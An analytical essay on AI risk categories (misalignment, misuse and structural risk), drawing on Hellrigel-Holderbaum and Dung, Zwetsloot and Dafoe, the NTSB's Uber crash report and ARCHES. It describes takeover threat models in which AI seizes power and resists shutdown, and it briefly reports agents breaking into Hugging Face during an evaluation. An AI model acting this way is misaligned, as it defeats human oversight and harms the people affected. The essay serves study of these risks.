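# Accident, misuse and structural risk: does the split between misalignment and misuse hold?

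## The claim that tool AI exchanges misalignment for misuse

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence commonly divide it into misalignment, in which an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a working system to do harm. Some researchers want developers to stop building powerful AI agents, which plan and act by themselves, and to build tools instead. One reply is that this only exchanges misalignment for misuse, since a tool will not act against its owner but can be used for harm as readily as for good. The same division appears in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, attributes to eight speakers the view that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger comes from the humans who direct them.

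In this literature, an accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car brakes hard for a plastic bag on the motorway and the driver behind runs into it. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims other than those its designers or users wanted it to have. For example, a program trained to settle customers' complaints, and scored by the number it closes, may learn to close them unanswered. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI for harmful ends, as when a fraudster clones a grandson's voice and phones his grandmother for money. Tool AI answers questions or carries out bounded tasks under human direction and does not pursue goals of its own over time. A translation program, for instance, translates a letter and then does nothing until someone gives it another.

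The older distinction was between accident and misuse, and accident included misalignment, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?*. The braking car and the complaints program both counted as accidents because nobody intended either result. Replacing accident with misalignment narrows the category and leaves out the car, which misread a bag and has no aims that could differ from its designers'. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call on, lists mistakes, misalignment, misuse and structural harms separately.

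### How the exchange is supposed to work

The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term aim is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference. A capable agent therefore has a reason to gather power and to stop people from switching it off, whatever its aim. A system with no goals of its own has neither reason, so a developer who leaves the goals out closes that route to catastrophe.

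An AI system without goals cannot refuse a request because of its likely consequences, since that would require the system to aim, in some sense, at one outcome over another. It would give a chemist the recipe for a nerve agent as readily as the recipe for a painkiller. On this view, a developer who builds such a system reduces the risk of misalignment but increases the risk of misuse.

The claim that tool AI "cannot refuse" is too strong, because developers train ordinary chatbots to decline dangerous requests and can put a filter in front of any tool. But a system without goals cannot set out to defeat a user who is working around the filter. A more careful claim is that choosing tool AI means losing that kind of resistance.

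### Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's dilemma

The most explicit statement that tool AI exchanges misalignment for misuse is in a footnote by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. The footnote accompanies an argument that is mostly about alignment, the effort to make an AI system try to do what its designers or users want. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, and they assume that it pursues goals.

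If developers fail to align such a system, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to disempower humanity, and by assumption it has the ability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a takeover catastrophe. If developers succeed, the system does what some group of humans wants, and that group gains more power than any technology has given anyone before. The group could seize control covertly or manipulate a population into welcoming its rule. They take the worry about this misuse catastrophe from Simon Friederich, who raised it in 2023. Misuse on this scale seems to require alignment, since nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions.

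Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not regard either half of the dilemma as proved. Sharadin (2024) had objected to the takeover argument on the grounds that extreme power seldom serves a goal better than moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power would better serve many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. They concede that a system may be much less likely to try to seize power if its goal is limited, like having fun tonight, or if it relies on learned rules of thumb and does little planning. A system could then be misaligned without being very dangerous, which somewhat weakens the dilemma.

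The link between alignment and misuse is also looser than Friederich suggested. Friederich treated it as true by definition, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that alignment is always alignment with some group, which they label A. If A is the board of one company, everyone else is exposed to misuse. If A contains every being whose interests count morally, the system has nobody to disregard, and the definition alone no longer implies a risk of misuse. Alignment also comes in degrees, so some amount may prevent takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. It can also be static, matching A's current goals, or dynamic, following those goals as they change. A dynamically aligned system is far more useful to a would-be dictator whose plans will need revising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore call the tradeoff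 between misalignment and misuse contingent, meaning that it depends on which techniques developers use and who gets hold of them.

They are rather pessimistic about the techniques in use when they wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model more helpful to whoever is using it, and a small amount of cheap further training can undo the refusals it has learned. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activations, for example to make it more honest, but can make it less honest just as effectively. It requires access to the model's internals, so the potential misusers are the model's designers, anyone who steals it, and, if a company publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), everyone else. They are more positive about robustness research,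 which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs and doesn't give anyone a new way to steer it. They admit that they have examined only a few techniques and that the matter is speculative.

An AGI that aims to resist misuse, and is far more capable than the people attempting it, should mostly succeed. Removing its agency removes that obstacle, which is why the authors write in the footnote that lower agency "reduces risks from misalignment" but "raises misuse risk". They think this tradeoff is plausibly independent of the one about alignment.

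The claim depends largely on AI agents having the goal of resisting misuse, which someone has to give them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that training will do so reliably. They also note that customers want an assistant that does as they ask, and that safety researchers often want corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system and therefore also redirect it. An agent built to meet these demands would not resist misuse, so replacing it with a tool would not weaken this particular safeguard.

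For systems short of AGI, the paper adds a qualification that seems even more damaging if one reads the footnote as a general law.

Agency makes misuse of these systems worse, because an agent can pursue a dangerous objective by itself once somebody has supplied it. A fraudster can leave an agent to find victims and answer their letters, which he would still have to do himself with a text generator. Agents also give attackers more ways in than a plain language model does. *How are AI agents used?* likewise says that the risks of misuse and misalignment both grow as agents gain autonomy, more complex goals and a wider range of actions. Below AGI, then, a developer who cuts agency can expect to lower both risks rather than exchange one for the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name no level of capability at which this stops being true, so it is hard to know whether a given policy in favour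 of tools would have the drawback described in their footnote.

### Measures that lower both risks

Some social measures may reduce the risks of both AI takeover and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these uniform improvements, and their main example is slowing a race between firms or states. Developers in a hurry have an incentive to be reckless, and a test they skip might have caught a misaligned system or a safeguard that a determined criminal could get past. A slower pace also gives regulators time to adapt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also include risk assessments by outsiders before deployment, clearer liability for harm, and checks on who is buying access to computing power. They give no measurements, but argue that if a measure of this kind reduces one of the risks, there is no clear reason to expect the other to rise.

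Other measures do involve trade-offs. More public funding for alignment research would support techniques that can also help people misuse AI. Publishing the weights of powerful models lets more people misuse them and makes them harder to keep aligned in use, but it also helps independent safety researchers and works against a monopoly.

Even so, the uniform improvements are evidence against a fixed exchange, in which every reduction in misalignment risk would increase the risk of misuse. They are still consistent with a weaker claim, that less agency means more misuse of AGI if everything else stays the same. But a policy in favour of tools is unlikely to leave everything else the same. If companies will give up agents only under an agreement that also slows the race between them, the agreement itself lowers the risk of misuse, and both risks could fall overall.

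Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think social conditions influence misuse more than they influence a sudden takeover. Institutions can do little about a sufficiently powerful system with hostile aims once it has escaped control, whereas misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who is monitoring them. So even if tool AI did shift risk from misalignment towards misuse, the shift might be worth making, because governments can do more about misuse.

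### Misuse and power in two proposals for less agentic AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting on it. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The training objective rewards accurate estimates, regardless of the system's effects on the real world. A forecast can still influence events, as when a predicted election result changes how people vote, so the system would make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist.

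Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use Scientist AI for research, including research on how to build smarter AI safely, and they also want it to serve as a guardrail on AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. This matters for the claim that tools cannot refuse, because a guardrail can stop a bad order with only an estimate and a threshold, without having goals. But somebody has to set the threshold and keep the guardrail switched on, so misuse is still possible. Bengio and colleagues count misuse by malicious actors among the dangers of unchecked AI agency, and they warn that some operators may deliberately release self-preserving systems, for profit or because they would like to see AI replace humanity. Such people will not install a guardrail voluntarily. Removing agency also leaves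 open who owns a Scientist AI and whose tolerance for risk it applies.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he would prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and permit most others as "Tool AI". His definition allows a program that bids at auctions without supervision, because the program is narrow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines tools more strictly, as specialised systems that humans use to solve specific problems, and distinguishes them from agents, which make decisions on our behalf. Aguirre's tools can have some autonomy, so they presumably still carry some risk of misalignment.

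Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, and in the chapter *Engineering the future* compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. Aguirre observes that a rich person of ill intent can already hire chemists to make a weapon, but has to find them and persuade them to commit a crime. A capable and loyal AI system removes these difficulties for a great many people. Improved versions of current safety training may be enough to prevent this while developers control access, but not once models are released to the public, because users can strip the training out. Aguirre therefore wants strong limits on release. Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe", provided they stay roughly as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Newer systems are already more powerful than that.

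Limits on release are in tension with Aguirre's other worry, concentrated power. Power might concentrate in a few companies, in governments or in the AI systems themselves, and a ban on AGI deals most directly with the last of these. For the other two, the chapter recommends public and non-profit developers, payment to the people whose data trained the models, public shareholdings in AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Building tool AI instead of AGI would not by itself create these institutions.

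Aguirre's 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, gives competition a larger role. The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, the notes to a May 2026 podcast episode, describes races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence that can concentrate power and undermine human agency. The remedies include liability, access limits, guardrails outside the model and international cooperation. According to Donline (2026), a supporter's blog, the series also proposes market incentives to build controllable tools rather than autonomous agents, as well as controls on computing power. The series builds on the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories blame a "race to replace" people for concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

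A company that sells a good product and ends up running much of the economy need not have meant to harm anybody, and its systems may have worked exactly as intended, so it is not obvious that this is misuse. The claim that tool AI exchanges misalignment for misuse does not cover such a case. Taken as a full account of how tools change risk, it assumes that every serious risk comes from a fault in either the system's aims or the user's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not accept that assumption themselves. They note that the split between misalignment and misuse leaves out structural risks, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) trace to the incentives and surroundings in which people and AI systems act.

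## How incentives cause harm without a malfunction or a malicious user

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the way most analysts then sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both labels describe only the last step in the chain of causes behind a harm: a person misused the technology, or a system did something unintended. Someone who looks only at that step will propose remedies only for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders. The chain is often much longer, and a government could have intervened earlier in it.

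Their example of a longer chain is the outbreak of the First World War. The European powers planned to move their armies by rail, on schedules that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis marked by defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates a structural cause but does not prove that one operated in 1914.

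Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by what would have to change for the risk to fall. Someone worried about misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology. Someone worried about accidents wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that changing one agent's behaviour would make the harm much less likely. The structural perspective considers situations where such a change would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

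The test concerns the level of risk, not whether a particular harm would have happened on a particular day. If one skier had stayed home, the avalanche might not have fallen that morning, but the snow would still have been a danger to the next skier.

### A tracking tool that makes war likelier

AI can itself strengthen the incentives that lead to harm, and the clearest case Zwetsloot and Dafoe give is nuclear deterrence. A state considering a nuclear attack must expect retaliation if some of its target's weapons would survive. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. States protect it largely by hiding weapons, for instance in submarines or on mobile launchers. By improving data collection and processing, AI could let a rival find them.

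Suppose one state builds an AI system that uses sonar recordings and satellite images to estimate where its rival's submarines are. The rival finds out, or suspects it. In the next crisis, the rival's leaders can no longer count on being able to retaliate if they wait, so they have a reason to escalate first, even if they only want to defend themselves. The first state can work this out too, which gives it a reason not to wait either. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, AI would have raised the risk of war even if the fighting that followed didn't involve AI.

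The tracking system fits the definition of a tool, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe were not writing about tool AI. It locates submarines, and people decide what to do with the information. The danger is not obviously misuse, as it would have to be if tool AI simply exchanged misalignment for misuse. A government that wants to locate a threat has an ordinary defensive motive, and navies hunted for one another's submarines long before AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that escalation in a crisis can be malicious, but their argument requires only that it need not be.

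The case also seems to pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. If one engineer refused to build the tracker, another would probably build it. If one government gave it up, its rival would have trouble verifying that and might keep acting as if the software were still in use. It is uncertain how likely any of this is, and the two researchers offer the scenario as an illustration that deserves attention, without claiming that it is probable.

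They see a similar problem in computer security. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will have more reason to break into one another's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Their civilian examples include monopoly, if AI gives big companies a growing advantage from their size, and loss of privacy, if personal data becomes easier to collect and sell.

### The Uber crash and the official investigation

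Existing incentives can also change what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigations later showed that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. On this account, career and market pressure contributed a good deal to what looked like a technical accident.

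The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, finished its investigation nine months after the article appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports part of the article's account and shows that the rest is more complicated.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It variously labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The commentators who had blamed the vision system were therefore at least partly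 right.

The car had two systems that could have braked in an emergency, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention only one. Uber's own software waited one second after detecting an emergency before it would brake hard, and then did so only if that could still prevent the collision. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Volvo, which made the car, had also fitted an automatic emergency brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies explained that the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

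The decision to leave a brake off thus seems to have mattered as much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought, but the reasons on the official record are technical. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions competitors or the chief executive, so they do not confirm the story about pressure. Pressure could still have played a part, because a company is unlikely to tell investigators that it took risks to impress its boss, and a fear of false alarms may partly be a fear of how a jerky car looks to a passenger.

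The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The self-driving unit had no safety division, and its supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Another contributing factor was Arizona's insufficient oversight of the testing. This is close to the problem Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, that regulators' lack of resources and competence is the usual obstacle to fixing structural problems within a country.

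Whether the crash passes their test depends on who counts as one actor. A different driver might well have saved Herzberg, but would have done much less to change the risk from Uber's testing. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and in under a year Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Uber as a company could do a great deal about the risk. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away from the road, and changed its own radar's frequency so that Volvo's brake could stay on. This suggests that many of the causes were inside Uber.

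Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a very similar complaint about focusing on the last step in a causal chain, but the chain Sumwalt described ran through a single organisation. The NTSB did not think that reforming Uber would be enough, because many other developers test on public roads. It asked the federal road safety regulator to require a safety assessment from all of them.

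No such regulator exists for states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". A government in that position may deploy a weapon it knows is unreliable.

### Whether structure is a category, and what counts as an accident

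Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, describe the Uber crash as partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives, and see no need to choose between the two. They treat structure primarily as a way of asking how incentives push even competent, well-meaning people towards harmful actions. Because one can ask this about any risk, it makes little sense to ask what share of catastrophic AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk.

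Clarke and Whittlestone describe some risks that need neither malice nor incompetence. One is the threat to second-strike forces. Another is that capable companies will gradually hand over control to AI systems, because any company that holds back will lose to its competitors. The split between accidents and misuse leaves these risks out, whether or not they are called a third category, so structure is more than a perspective on the incentives behind accidents and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that one could define such a category, for risks in which incentives matter most, but warn that its boundaries would be vague.

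Clarke went further in a later reply to a comment under the post, saying that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from "a complicated mixture of all three". Clarke now thought it unnecessary and confusing to sort risks by which of these is "mostly" to blame, since nobody can say what "mostly" means. This is good advice for explaining a harm that has already happened, but it is less helpful to someone deciding which cause to work on, who would still want to know whether changing one actor would make much difference.

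David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to the labels "accident" and "misuse" because of what they imply about blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, much like climate change. Developers gain from releasing a risky system while everyone else bears much of the danger, so without regulation he expects them to be reckless. Calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, but as Krueger writes in the discussion below the post, "A known side-effect is not an accident." The word "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world, and he thinks almost nobody wants that. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves.

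Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To Shah, the word "structural", rather than "accident", sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but added that people who think in terms of accidents may conclude that developers simply need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will push them to be less careful.

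This part of the dispute is about connotations, and the Tempe investigation suggests that an explanation can both assign blame and identify structural causes. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the NTSB report that the crash "was not an accident", because everything about it was predictable except the exact time and place. He criticised the driver, the pedestrian, Uber and the federal regulator, which had left safety to voluntary guidance.

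Steven Byrnes, another commenter, gave a more substantial defence of the split. Byrnes wanted to distinguish cases where an AGI kills everyone although the people who switched it on did not want that from cases where it kills everyone because they did. Newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI catastrophe is about the second kind of case, so it is useful to have a name for the first. The two seem to cover every case, since people either wanted an outcome or did not. But later in the same discussion Byrnes agreed that an AGI can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause a disaster that is nobody's misuse. For example, two countries could fight a war with obedient AGIs and humanity could die in the crossfire without either side being a bad actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had said that the two labels obscure this possibility of harm without a malicious user.

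### How current classifications treat structural risk

Some of the people in this argument went on to write a new classification together. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, and Dafoe is one of the authors. They name four areas of risk:

- Misuse, in which a user tells the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
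- Misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or systems, and which a change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented.

The last definition is the 2019 test with AI systems added to the list of actors. Under these definitions, the submarine tracker would be a structural risk. It would not be misuse, because a navy that commissions a tracker and uses it to find submarines is doing what the developer wanted. The Uber software's failure to recognise a pedestrian would be a mistake, although Shah and colleagues do not count a single car crash as severe harm.

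Shah and colleagues then plan almost entirely for misuse and misalignment, and their reasons are the best defence of the two-way split. They group risks by the kind of remedy each needs, and say that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary, either the user or the AI system, so a developer must build defences that hold up against deliberate attack. Mistakes involve no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already makes severe harm from human mistakes very rare. Structural risks often each need a separate solution, and many call for new norms or institutions that no developer can create alone, so a company has reason to concentrate on misuse and misalignment, which it can do something about.

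This is a sensible way to divide up work, but it does not show that the remaining risks are small. Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category" and say that governance is at least as important as the technical measures. Their own plan also depends on governance, because if one developer installs safeguards against misuse and another does not, a criminal can use the second developer's system. Their argument about mistakes has an exception for military uses, where they think severe harm is more plausible because competition could lead a government to deploy AI despite the danger. The split may therefore be useful to a company's engineers but mislead a government that treats it as a complete list of risks.

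The *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, offers a classification with a wider audience. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" here is narrower than "structural", because the two chapters under that heading cover effects of AI on society, specifically on jobs and human autonomy. The report's section on risks has no chapter on pressure on developers to cut corners, which is an effect of society on AI.

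In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues class cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, and the break-in had features of both. If it was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, Krueger would presumably not call it an accident. The test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose would then point first to OpenAI, since better safeguards at one company might have prevented the break-in.

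## Harm from many systems and many owners, with no one responsible

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the incentives around a technology. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked how AI could cause human extinction and what technical researchers might do to prevent it. One of their answers is that many AI systems, built by people who never coordinated, could together become something that nobody designed or can stop.

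The argument does not depend on whether AI is a tool or an agent. Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and so may the people who built them. By this definition, a single spam filter is an AI system, and so are all the trading programs on a stock exchange taken together.

The definition in ARCHES matters for tool AI as a policy, though the paper is not about that policy. The usual case for tool AI relies on instrumental convergence, which applies only to systems with goals. Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid assuming that dangerous AI must resemble a rational agent. They care about what a collection of systems does to the world, whether or not its parts have goals.

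### AI that nobody could stop

A prepotent AI technology, as Critch and Krueger define it, would transform the Earth once deployed at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry. No group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Altering only the form of the change doesn't count as stopping it.

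A system could be prepotent without being better than humans at everything. It might be enough to outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, to persuade nations to give up control of their resources, or to copy itself faster than people could respond. Similarly, a virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system.

Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to be fatal unless people work hard to make it safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, whereas machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most ways of transforming a planet would therefore make it uninhabitable for humans. They call prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment. Their other word for it, "unsurvivable", is less confusing because the definition describes the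 result, not the system's aims.

Developers don't pick systems at random, which weakens this argument. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much care people take, but they have no theory of how much care is enough. They also ask why anyone would take the risk when they could build "highly beneficial non-prepotent AI", which is close to what supporters of tool AI want.

### From one owner and one system to many of each

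ARCHES treats the use of AI as delegation, in which humans hand a task to one or more systems. There are four kinds, and the number of humans always comes first:

- Single/single: a shopkeeper lets one program set prices.
- Single/multi: the shopkeeper adds a second program to order stock.
- Multi/single: three business partners share one program.
- Multi/multi: every shop in town has its own owners and its own programs.

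An organisation can count as a single human party if it is united enough for an AI system to deal with it as one person.

Most technical research on catastrophic AI risk had focused on single/single delegation, in which one party delegates to one AI system. This is already hard, but Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful system would stay in that situation for long. Outsiders would want a share in controlling it, and its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never expected it to work. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to reproduce what it does. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis, which holds that soon after single/single delegation works for a powerful system, there will probably be incentives for more people to share control of it and for more such systems to appear.

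All of these pressures would apply to a tool. If a company had a program that could design cheaper batteries, investors would want to own part of it and competitors would want to copy it, even if the program did nothing until an engineer typed in a question. But the thesis is only about incentives, and a government might still keep a powerful system secret or restrict who can build one.

### Five ways to deploy AI that humanity could not survive

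Critch and Krueger sort deployments of unsurvivable AI with a series of questions about the developers. They do not relate the resulting types to accident and misuse, so the last column below is an interpretation. "Accident" in that column has its older, wider meaning, which includes misalignment.

| Type | What happens | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | No single team is mainly responsible for developing the AI. | Neither |
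| 1b | A team fails to recognise that its AI is, or will become, prepotent. | Accident |
| 1c | A team recognises that its AI is prepotent but wrongly believes that humanity will survive it. | Accident |
| 1d | A team recognises the danger, but the deployment happens against its wishes. | Either, depending on the cause |
| 1e | A team voluntarily allows the deployment. | Mostly misuse |

Type 1d includes a laboratory that releases its AI by mistake, which is an accident, and a terrorist group that seizes the AI by force, which is misuse. It also includes a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the effects of an AI system it used to live with, even though the system has not changed and nobody has misused it.

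Type 1e, too, is only partly misuse. A military group that builds unsurvivable AI to threaten its enemies is misusing it, but Critch and Krueger also include developers who do not care whether humanity survives and developers persuaded by a bad argument to build such AI. The indifferent developers resemble the reckless ones Krueger described in 2023.

To illustrate type 1a, Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A deploys a powerful system for managing machine learning projects online. The system isn't prepotent, because it lacks one key ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger compare this to climate change, in which countries follow their own economic incentives and the danger comes from their combined emissions.

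The disaster is an accident in the sense that neither group intended it. The usual remedy for accidents is more careful engineering, but Group A could have tested its system thoroughly and correctly found that it was not prepotent, and Group B released only an algorithm. The example is less convincing as a case where one actor's behaviour makes little difference, because a more cautious Group A could have prevented this disaster by stopping its system from adopting new code from the internet. To show that the risk would have stayed about the same, the example would need to include other groups running similar systems with fewer restrictions.

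### An economy that no longer needs people

ARCHES has a better example in type 2b, the economic displacement of humans. Critch and Krueger describe this as one of several social conditions that make the five kinds of deployment more likely. In the example, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, which run without human staff, to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient or transparent. These corporations outcompete human-run ones. Some move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials. Eventually they can sustain and expand an economy without any human workers or customers.

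At that point people have nothing the corporations need, so they can no longer influence the corporations by refusing to trade. The corporations' waste and resource use could then make the Earth uninhabitable, unless the leading corporations coordinated to provide something like welfare and environmental protection. Critch and Krueger classify this as a potential case of type 1a, because nobody developed or deployed the economy as a whole.

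This argument has a gap, because people who have lost their bargaining power may still be able to stop the corporations. A government does not usually need to be a company's customer to close it down. For the economy to be prepotent, the corporations would also have to be able to resist the law and, if necessary, the army. Critch and Krueger say only that the loss of leverage "could" amount to prepotence.

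Autonomous corporations are not tools, so a rule that allowed only tools would forbid them. The rule would have to hold in every country where someone could profit from breaking it.

Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) describes the same kind of economy from one customer's point of view. Bob is deciding whether to buy AI software that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if everyone buys such software, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the software devotes all the resources in the universe to making 21st-century businesses flourish, and the future is worthless.

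Grace's definitions of misuse, misalignment and accident depend on who wanted the bad outcome, and Bob's case has some of each. Bob knowingly chose a thriving business over humanity's long-term future, which looks like misuse. The software has the peculiar goal, which is misalignment. The legislators who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that the outcome required both Bob's choice and the software's misalignment, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

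Bob is careless rather than malicious, so he is not a misuser under a definition of misuse that requires harmful ends. The example is also encouraging for supporters of tool AI, because if the outcome requires both a careless buyer and software with its own long-term goal, replacing the software with a tool would prevent it, however careless Bob is. In this case, less agency would reduce the risk of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse.

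### What ARCHES leaves out

AI counts as prepotent only if even a unanimous humanity could not stop it. This excludes many structural risks, which are dangerous because people could stop them but cannot agree to. The two governments in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's submarine scenario could switch off their tracking systems at any time, so these systems are not prepotent, and a nuclear war that the trackers helped to cause would not appear in the table above. Critch and Krueger also set aside cases in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does, although they say that these may be very important.

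The five types in ARCHES also leave out hazardous technologies that AI helps people develop, such as new biological weapons. This is the kind of misuse that worries critics of tool AI. The fact that misuse appears mostly under one of the five types therefore does not show that it is a small part of the problem.

Critch and Krueger do not predict that any of their scenarios will happen. They give evidence for both optimism and pessimism about people's ability to coordinate. In 1973 scientists discovered that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and only 14 years later countries signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a reason for pessimism, because trading algorithms belonging to competing firms interacted and share prices collapsed. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) puts the loss at more than $1 trillion within minutes,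 and notes that people later reversed the damage.

The flash crash is evidence that systems with different owners can together cause harm that none of the owners planned, but it is much weaker evidence that such harm would be permanent. The Montreal Protocol is encouraging, but it dealt with one family of chemicals, whereas an autonomous economy would be producing much of what people buy. Critch and Krueger recommend that researchers start working on multi/multi delegation before the world needs it, without taking an optimistic or pessimistic position.

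### Later versions of the idea

Critch and Russell proposed a new classification of harm from AI that starts with whether anyone is responsible. It covers harm to whole societies as well as extinction. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. If no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", for which they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The other five types are AI with a bigger impact than its creators expected, AI with a worse impact than they expected, wilful indifference, weapons made by criminals, and weapons made by states. Indifference has its own category here, whereas ARCHES grouped it with malice.

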